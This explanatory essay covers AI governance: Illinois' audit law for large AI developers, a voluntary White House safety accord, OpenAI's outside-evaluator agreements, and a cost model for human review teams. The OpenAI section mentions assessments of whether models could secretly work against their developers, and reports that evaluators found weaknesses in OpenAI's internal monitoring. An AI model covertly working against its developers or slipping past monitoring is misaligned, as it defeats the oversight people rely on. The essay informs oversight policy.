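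Illinois requires outside audits of large AI developers. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the law covers developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors will check whether a developer follows its published safety framework. The developer must publish a redacted summary of the audit report and give the full report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

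The developer writes the framework, so it could weaken a safeguard there and still pass the audit. But it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Most severe failures that threaten an ordinary firm are smaller.

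TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without any national standards, as Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That is a fair criticism for the first few years, although auditors cannot develop standards without doing audits. A greater weakness is that the maximum penalty is only $3 million. Anthropic would lose about $620 million, roughly 200 times as much, if it lost a tenth of six weeks' revenue from its newer models. Schweikert adds that the bill gives private citizens no new right to sue. A bad audit report might still hurt a company more than the fine, by alarming customers or giving the victims of a later failure evidence for an ordinary lawsuit.

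The White House accord covers more of a company's organisation but has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six AI companies. The evaluator and the internal team both report to an independent board committee, similar to the arrangement that worked for banks with strong risk officers. But *US AI accord* (Business Standard, 2026) notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose an evaluator and agree with it on what to examine.

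### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI was the first signatory to show in detail what such an agreement might look like. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, which it presented as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

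METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

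These investigations are substantial, and outsiders can find things a company has missed. During a three-week pilot in the summer, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this.

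The terms give OpenAI considerable control. Apollo's six people will work there for four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff they can approach. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She argues that outsiders discover their blind spots by talking with employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

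Apollo's new agreement with OpenAI has better publication terms than some earlier agreements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

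None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). For detecting quiet cuts to safeguards, this is the biggest gap in what they will examine. If OpenAI shortened its testing or reassigned a monitoring team, the assessors might never hear about it. They also cannot stop a release, so their influence depends on what they can publish and who reads it.

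### When the law protects a useless safeguard

A legal duty to employ reviewers can also do harm by forcing a firm to keep an ineffective team. In the running example, a team that catches 25% of serious faults wastes $1 million a year, and under a strict mandate that waste would continue indefinitely. The firm might also stop looking for a better safeguard because it had already complied with the law.

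Cutting a team that catches 75% also costs an expected $1 million a year. If there were only the two kinds of team, and a regulator had to treat every firm alike, a mandate would therefore pay for itself only if more than half of the teams were good. Reviewers often overlook rare faults, so the regulator should not assume that most teams are good.

But a regulator need not treat every firm alike. Suppose half of the firms have good teams and half have weak ones.

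| Rule | Average cost per firm per year, including expected losses |
|---|---|
| Every firm must keep its review team | $4m |
| Firms may cut their teams, and all do | $4m |
| Firms test their teams and keep only the good ones | $3.5m |

Testing saves an average of $500,000 a year per firm compared with either blanket rule. Sixty-seven planted faults are more than enough to distinguish 75% from 25%, and reading them costs about $134 at $2 each. Designing them would cost far more, but well under $500,000 a year.

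European aviation already requires human screeners and measures their performance, so having a person at the screen is not enough. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that, at many airports, a screener who scores too low on planted images must retrain and pass an examination before returning to work.

A regulator could go further and cap the expected loss while leaving the choice of safeguard to the firm. With a cap of $2 million a year, a firm with the good team would qualify, and so would one that replaced its reviewers with automatic limits that halved the largest loss. A firm with the weak team would not, because its expected loss would still be $3 million.

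Such a rule needs an agreed fault rate, which banks and their supervisors found hard to settle. It also needs someone outside the firm to plant the faults, because the firm would plant easy ones. Where neither is possible, the best rule may be simply to require firms to keep their reviewers. A firm should still be able to apply to drop them if it can show that they catch too little and that something else will limit the loss.
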